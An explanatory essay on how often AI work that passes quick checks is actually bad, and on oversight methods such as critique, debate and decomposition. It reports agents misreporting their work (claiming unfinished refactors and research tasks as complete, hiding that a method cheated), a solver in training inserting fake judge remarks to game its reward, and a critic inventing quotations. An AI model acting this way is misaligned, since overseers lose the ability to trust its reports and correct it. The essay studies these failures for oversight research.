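Outsiders cannot see how a developer trained a model, but they can estimate how much of its accepted work is bad. They take output that has passed a quick check, have someone examine it thoroughly, and count how often the verdict changes. A developer needs this estimate before relying on any of the accepted work.

### Code that passes its tests

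Automated tests check more than a shallow review does because they run the code, but Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong solutions can still pass them.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with a full human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

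The fall from 38% to zero is based on few cases, because only 4 of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and only one failed to do what the task asked. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. All four were unfinished by the standards of a large project, but someone who just wanted a working function might have been happy with three of them.

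METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and with better judges. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, and asked them to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. Five models wrote the patches to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches.

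The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. As a control, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad.

METR corrects for this by dividing by 0.68. Its figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Let s be the share of those patches that were good enough. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, then

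0.68 × s ≈ 0.38,

which makes s about 56%. So roughly 44% of the patches that passed were not good enough, in line with METR's own summary that about half would not be merged. Averaged over all the problems, including those where the AI failed the tests, the corrected merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much bad work passes the tests. Five models each attempted 95 problems, producing 475 patches in total, of which 210 failed the tests. If about 117 of the 265 that passed were also bad, the tests missed a little over a third of the bad patches.

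Maintainers could reject a patch for not solving the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. Pickiness about style alone doesn't seem to explain the AI patches' low scores. When METR counted a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, about 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard, but the AI patches still scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

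The comparison is unfair to the models in that they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. All five models are also more than a year old.

The gap between test scores and merge rates may be growing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests without solving the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better code quality. Across all five models, the merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

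### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, all of which OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. For example, the tests for one problem covered three bugs when the description included only one.

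OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others but could not guess what the faulty tests required would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

METR found far fewer mistakes of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and thought the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. Both findings could be right. An overly strict test rejects valid work only when someone submits a correct solution, and nearly all the patches in that small sample may have been incorrect.

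Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem statement did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled it from the software's release notes. In other probes, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced parts of the benchmark's official solutions. A pass on such problems may show that the model has seen the answer, and is weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

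The benchmark had itself passed a check. Before its release in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every problem to remove these flaws. OpenAI later abandoned it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### Long tasks for agents

Benchmark problems at least come with tests, but when an agent works alone for hours on a loosely described job, the quickest check is often to read its own account of what it did. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes what he found when he checked the work itself, mostly while using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

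Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large tasks and then reported the tasks as finished. Greenblatt once gave it a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, told it to be thorough, and found that it had skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Its reports tended to contain long lists of completed work, sometimes with checkmarks. He almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work. When agents did report failure, they tended to attribute it to something outside their control, or to describe a result as impossible when it was probably only difficult.

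His most detailed example is a refactoring, or reorganising code without changing its purpose. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async", a style in which a program can work on one job while another is waiting. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan that listed what to change and included testing the changes.

The model then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones by default. It implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests all passed because they ran the old code. Its summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which made the omission sound like a design decision.

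Greenblatt spot-checked the program and found things that didn't work. When he asked the model how the new code worked, it did not mention that parts were missing. He then asked whether it had done the refactoring, and it said it hadn't. He explicitly told it to remove the old versions and make everything use async. It did only part of this, again without mentioning what it had left out. He had to ask several times whether it had completed everything.

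Someone who relied on the tests or the summary would have accepted this work. Even asking how the code worked didn't reveal the failure. Greenblatt discovered it when he ran the program and when he asked about the one thing he had wanted.

He had a similar experience with a dataset of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer. The questions in the agent's first version gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent displayed a nicely formatted sample without comment. It pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

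Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, although Greenblatt thinks this is mostly because of its larger context window. He also saw it cheat much more brazenly than Opus 4.5. In one case, he asked an agent to merge several other agents' competing methods for raising a score and explain how they differed. One of the methods had got its high score by cheating. The merging agent knew this but didn't say so until he asked, by which point he had wasted time having it combine and tune the results.

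These observations come from one expert, Greenblatt, whose use of the models is unusual. He picks hard tasks that are difficult to check and lets agents run for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to run into these problems much less. He gives no failure rates.

Broader reports suggest that other users see the same behaviour, but they don't give the missing rates. Nolan writes that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including changing code that didn't exist. As Nolan reports it, the AMD engineer's large audit of Claude Code describes behaviours such as stopping early but doesn't count how many finished jobs were bad.

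### Six days of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested later models on much longer work and had better-informed people examine the results. They took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, extra computing for experiments, and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

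The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

The agents started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested these on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, concluded that the hypotheses were false, and presented this as a substantial finding. An experiment with too little data usually finds no effect, even when there is one to find. Someone who skimmed such a paper would see a hypothesis, an experiment and a result, and would have to think about the dataset to realise it could not have answered the question.

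Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished early, having spent less than half of the $3,000. When reviewers objected to the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They also broke explicit rules, including the paper's length limit.

Hardly anyone would have mistaken these papers for good ones, though. The study describes them as dense and unclear, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working never recommended acceptance. So the study is good evidence about how well agents do research, but it provides little evidence about how often their bad research gets past a reviewer.

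Two papers are also a very small sample. The authors knew an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

They devised this method because they don't trust the usual one, which is to send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether they get in. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Papers are easy to generate, so a developer could submit many and mention only the successes. Conference reviewers are also unreliable, even when they judge papers written by humans. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees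 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Anyone choosing between research ideas sees only proposals, without the results a conference reviewer can look at. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much judgments of an idea change after someone tries it.

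The ideas came from the group's earlier study in 2024. Human experts had written some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and safety. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each idea had rated the AI ideas higher.

In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random from the topics they knew. They could change the details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper. A pool of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of each idea. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 19 human and 24 AI ideas.

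| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ideas, but that final gap could be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point. The study therefore supports the claim that reviewers overrated AI ideas on paper, but leaves open whether those ideas were worse than the human ones.

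The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, they tended to assume that a method would work and ask how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked in the proposals. One AI idea had impressed a reviewer because the proposal called for native speakers of different languages to judge the model's output. The researcher who carried it out used another model as the judge, and a later reviewer complained. Five other AI ideas lost a human evaluation in the same way, but the main result holds without these six.

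The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them, about 94 hours against 113, which might account for some of the difference. But reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score and thought they had followed the original ideas about equally well. A more serious limitation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, and the gap might not be the same size with a current one. For individual ideas, the scores on paper were in most cases only weakly correlated with the scores after the ideas were carried out. AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper even tended to score somewhat lower on excitement later.

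### Proofs graded by referees

The most recent evidence comes from mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Four AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, attempted the problems and produced 39 proofs. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs, at least two per proof, without being told which system had written each one.

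A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees considered an error minor if they would trust any competent mathematician in the field to fix it, without needing to check the correction themselves. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof, and one of those proofs used a new approach that impressed the referees.

This doesn't mean that 70% of the proofs were right, because a problem counts as solved if one system out of four gets it right. Somebody still has to find out which of the four proofs to believe. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an idea of what the referees were up against: *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used a selection of 16 proofs from this exercise to test automatic checkers, and the 13 flawed ones contained 24 known errors. (The selection left out one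 especially error-prone system, so 13 in 16 is not a failure rate either.)

The referees repeatedly noticed that AI proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Sometimes the only support for a key claim was an appeal to "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. This makes the common practice of spot-checking a few steps unreliable. If a proof has 40 steps and the hardest one is wrong, a reader who checks five at random will find the error only one time in eight, and will probably come away impressed by how careful the other steps are. Greenblatt's agents also tended to skip the hardest part of a job.

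First Proof released a third batch of ten new problems on 14 October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, of five systems, ProofCouncil passed on nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, MerLean on four, Siege on three and Humanize on none. Again, a pass allows for minor errors. The problems and the scoring rules had both changed since June, so the results do not show how much AI systems had improved since then.

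How often an AI's proof is wrong varies between systems, even for the same ten problems in the same month, and depends partly on whether a system ever submits nothing when it fails to find a proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted proofs for only five of the problems, and three passed. MerLean solved one more problem than Siege, but if it submitted a proof for all ten, a mathematician who trusted every proof would have accepted six bad ones from MerLean and two from Siege. A scoreboard that gives zero for both a wrong proof and no proof hides this difference.

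### When nobody can give a second verdict

All these studies depend on a better verdict than the first check can give, whether from a maintainer, a finished experiment or a specialist who already has a proof. Some alignment research has this too. Six of the 43 ideas that Si and colleagues tested were about safety. Two of the AI-written ones proposed ways to defend language models against misuse, and once carried out they scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, well above the AI average of 3.4. Two projects prove very little, but researchers were able to test both ideas on an existing model.

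They cannot do the same for a claim about how a much more capable successor will behave. No one in alignment has maintained such a system for years and learned what usually breaks.

Researchers could still borrow Kirgis and colleagues' design and ask people with unpublished alignment papers to grade an agent's attempt at the same questions. This would probably catch weak experiments and conclusions that don't follow, but it would not catch a mistaken assumption that the graders share with the rest of the field.

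The second review's rejection rate tells us how much accepted work is bad only if we know how much of the bad work the review catches. Let b be the share of accepted work that is bad, and let c be the share of that bad work that the second review catches. If the second review never rejects good work, it will reject a share b × c of the accepted work. Suppose it rejects 10%. If it catches all the bad work, then 10% of the accepted work was bad. If it catches only a fifth of the bad work, then half of the accepted work was bad, and the review missed most of it.

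Repeated reviews and years of use give some idea of how large c is for code. Nobody knows how large it is for hard-to-check alignment work, and it could only be measured using errors that somebody has already recognised.

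## Can debate, critique and decomposition make reviewers good enough?

Adding reviewers helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 101 reviewers independently vote on whether a study's conclusion holds. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If something misleading about the study lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and a bigger panel would do even worse. More reviews therefore help with random errors, but when errors are systematic, each reviewer needs help seeing the study differently, which scalable oversight methods try to provide.

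To see how debate, critique and decomposition are meant to work, suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes a model honest, because the trained model answered 97% of 2,000 test questions truthfully. But the answers to all the questions are in an encyclopedia, so the model may have learned to tell the truth only when somebody can check. Reviewers who assume that an honesty test measures honesty will all miss this.

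### Critique

In critique, a model looks for flaws in the work and a person decides which are real. The critique might be that all 2,000 answers are easy to look up, which a reviewer could confirm in minutes even if they would never have thought to check. But it might instead be that 2,000 questions are too few, and a reviewer who believed that would ask for more questions of the same kind and still miss the real flaw.

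OpenAI researchers, including Leike, tried using models to critique summaries in 2022 and code in 2024, the latter with a model called CriticGPT. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws in both, though the critics sometimes made up problems. The 2022 study, by William Saunders and colleagues, also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Stronger models will therefore make a reviewer's job easier only if they improve faster at criticising than at writing answers that are hard to criticise.

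Elasky and colleagues used newer models and counted both missed flaws and false alarms. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In a comparison setup called consultancy, the judge heard only the first model defend its answer.

The experiments used five pairs of strong and weak models. In three pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's false-pass rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge wrongly rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two, the critic made no difference. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and letting the models argue further changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairs where the critic helped. On programming problems, a second model arguing for the answer was no substitute for a critic.

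The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critique. One of the judges that did not benefit was gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised the critique.

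Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish that explanation. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and again reported that debate helped all but the weakest pairs.

Prover-verifier games train the author instead of assisting the reader. The author is a strong model, the prover, which learns to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, can assess. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2024 to make language models' answers easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method optimises for clear reasoning, not for true conclusions. In the example, the agent might learn to describe its honesty test clearly, which would help a reviewer who already suspected the test's questions but not one who trusted them.

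### Why lying should be hard

If a critic finds nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the work is sound or the critic missed something. Debate gives the critic an incentive to look harder. Two equally capable models argue for opposite conclusions before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that models trained to win debates would learn to give answers they could defend.

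In the example, one debater cites the 97% score as evidence of honesty. The other replies that anyone could look up the answers. If the first denies this, the second can pick a question and show the judge the encyclopedia entry. The judge can check whether the entry contains the answer, even without being able to tell whether a model is honest.

Debate relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim commits the liar to further claims that also have to hold up, while the opponent needs to expose only one of them. Irving and his co-authors supported this idea with a result from complexity theory, but whether real arguments before real judges work this way is an empirical question.

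A judge can settle questions in NP by checking a single short argument, and any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions of the form "Is this plan free of flaws?", for which a "yes" may have no short proof that the judge could check.

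A board game shows why an opponent can make a claim so much easier to check. Suppose White and Black make 20 moves each, with 10 options per move, and somebody claims that White can force a win. Checking this directly could mean working out White's reply to each of 10²⁰ sequences of Black's moves. In a debate, the claimant plays White, a sceptic plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins after 40 moves. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

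Real debaters are not perfect, and finding the best move can take an impossible amount of computation. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount. A dishonest debater can still learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors.

### Human judges

People can benefit from a model they can't fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help.

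Evidence that debate helps took longer to appear. In early experiments, people who read one or two rounds of argument got no better at answering hard questions about a text. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 when they hid the text from the judges, so the judges could learn about it only from the debaters. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw, and found much weaker and less consistent benefits. Some of the gains in Khan's study probably came from debaters giving judges information they lacked. A reviewer of an alignment paper usually has the whole paper and needs help seeing what is wrong with it.

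People's existing beliefs are one source of systematic error. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that in an experiment on factual claims about COVID-19, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on little-known scientific and technological developments. Some participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others, instead of reading a debate, questioned a single adviser who had been assigned one of the statements to defend. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the general topic.

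| Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate raised the average judge's accuracy from below 50% to above it. Extra reviewers only become useful above 50%, and the groups that voted did end up more accurate than individuals.

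The improvement is still modest, since people who read a debate were right only 57.6% of the time and a coin toss would be right half the time. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people read a debate on their own and about 80 questioned an adviser, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also happened to start lower, so some of its rise may have been a return to the average. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

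Confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. People who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A developer who acted only on these verdicts would have to set aside nearly three-quarters of the cases and would still be wrong on a quarter of the rest.

### AI judges

People are too slow to judge most of what a model produces in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about their work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

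In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when it started with a true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% despite a false belief, but was still wrong about four times out of five. Instructing a model to hold a belief is an imperfect substitute for a real bias, especially as these judges were also told to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons.

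Increasing the number of AI judges on a panel from three to seven made no significant difference to accuracy. When seven identical models discussed a case, judges in a minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those in a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models alone.

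### Training a model to face a critic

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly once a model is trained to persuade it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. Its verdicts were the only training signal apart from penalties for format and length. In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised each solution before the judge decided, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

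Without the critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the solver's true accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed close to its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed high than that its peak was slightly higher. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

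The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when it was instructed to confirm them, because attacking earned more reward. Without a length limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Against a weaker version of the judge, it invented quotations and put its accusations in bold and capitals. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge more reliable, although Elasky and colleagues had found that replies added nothing when they used debate only to judge finished answers.

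Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a dishonest critic, because the developer discards it after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are more worried about the word limit, which may stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In 150 words, the critic could easily point out that the honesty questions were simple to look up, but it might not have room to explain a flaw buried in the statistics of a long paper.

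Another of the team's experiments raises doubts about whether truth has an advantage in persuading the judge. They used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was hard to sway or that its feedback was too noisy.

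The experiment's results on reward hacking are encouraging for checkable problems, but it didn't test fuzzy tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on those tasks.

### When the gap widens

Overseers will also have to cope with models that become much stronger than they are. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between unequal players and give the players Elo ratings, as in chess. A player who is d points behind wins with probability

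1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

They estimated how these ratings depend on general ability in four games, including debate and a game about backdoors hidden in code. In their model, a player's rating rises linearly with general ability between a floor, where the player is incompetent, and a ceiling, where extra ability no longer helps. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate did best for a given difference in rating, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the stronger system improved.

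One response is to oversee in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. In a simplified calculation, suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and the rules of the game give every overseer a 300-point advantage. Overseeing the final system directly leaves the overseer 100 points behind, with a 36% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

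Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps under more realistic assumptions. In the toy example, two steps are best, but the whole process still fails more than half the time.

### Splitting the question

Some claims are too large for anyone to judge at once. Decomposition splits them into parts, and splits those parts again, until a person can judge each one. The claim "This training method makes the model honest" might become three questions: whether the model really answered 97% of the questions truthfully, whether the test included situations where the model could gain by lying, and whether the model could tell it was being tested. A person can answer the first by counting the truthful answers, but the other two need to be split further.

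Several training schemes build on this idea. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, people break hard tasks into easier ones they can evaluate, then combine the results to build up a system's abilities. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, developers train models to predict human preferences and use those models to give feedback to others. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, increasingly capable reward models then help train increasingly powerful AI systems. An error at an early stage can spread to later ones.

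Debate can greatly reduce the work that decomposition requires. Splitting a claim into five parts, then splitting each part the same way until there are four levels, produces 625 small claims. In a debate, an opponent can choose which part to attack at each level, so a person judges only the one small claim where the debate ends. This works only if the opponent can tell which parts are false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

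In 2020 the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to defeat this scheme. The debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a debater who breaks a simple claim about arithmetic into difficult questions about prime numbers.

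The judge can't simply believe an opponent who says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument. Having the opponent pick a step at random won't help much either. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, the opponent will find it only 1% of the time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

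The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw to conclude that an argument is probably wrong. Even if it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. It will struggle to do this if it can't find the flaw in its own argument, and if it can, it would have to draw attention to the weak step.

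This example also shows why the method needs an assumption called stability, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the conclusion. If the estimator had given each of the 100 steps a 99.9% chance, it would have rated the whole argument about 90% likely to be true. No estimator can reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9% for a statement about how a model will behave. An argument with several separate lines of support would be less sensitive to such small differences.

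When stability fails, the method becomes less useful but not less safe, according to its inventors. A correct argument may lose, but an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument. For a developer deciding whether to build a dangerous system, rejecting a correct argument is better than accepting an incorrect one. But if most good arguments about alignment turned out to be fragile, the method could reject many of them.

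The guarantee also requires that the argument break down into small claims that somebody can judge correctly, and that training bring both models close to their best strategies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a full safety case built on debate needs further assumptions about training and deployment.

Guan and Hou tried to train such a system on questions about long passages, but it barely learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou see this as a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not a refutation of the theory. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a model that writes incoherent subclaims can't show how a competent debater would behave.

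### Putting the answers back together

Even if a person could judge every part correctly, someone would still have to combine the judgements into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving himself, argue that existing methods offer no good way to do this.

The main claim in a debate is usually a deduction, which must be true if its parts are true and the logic is valid. But evidence that a model is honest only makes honesty more likely. Several studies may support it, but they might all be wrong for the same reason if they all assume that the model can't recognise a test.

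An opponent in a debate could raise that possibility. The judge would then have to decide how likely the shared assumption is to fail and how much of the evidence depends on it, which may be as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about other parts of a decomposition. For example, someone must judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to its successor, and experts may disagree. They still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

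They suggest reducing how much evidence anyone has to combine. An agent could carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and developers would score the new studies by how accurate those predictions were. People could then examine these few studies closely.

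### A test on hard-to-check work

All the experiments described here used questions with known answers, because measuring the judges' accuracy requires them. Testing a method on hard-to-check work requires questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges cannot easily work out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, or research completed after the model's training data ends. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team searches for them with AI help.

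Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth on fuzzy tasks. This would be much cheaper than recruiting specialists, but it would miss any mistake that the stronger judge shares with the weaker one.

A convincing test of claims like the one about honesty would use finished studies, some of which specialists know to be wrong. The judges would be capable researchers from other fields, and the set would include studies that most of them misjudge without help. Some judges would get a critique, a debate or a decomposition, while others would get only more time. Experimenters would first train the AI to persuade similar judges, because the worst behaviour in the DeepMind experiment developed during training. Some cases should consist of several sound studies that share a doubtful assumption, so that judges have to consider them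 together.

The method would succeed if judges who used it passed fewer bad conclusions than judges given extra time instead, without rejecting many more good ones, and if this advantage lasted as the AI trained for longer. The share of bad conclusions they passed would also have to be low enough for the work in question. If only 20 proposals in 1,000 were sound, reviewers could pass only about 0.2% of the unsound ones for 90% of what they passed to be sound.

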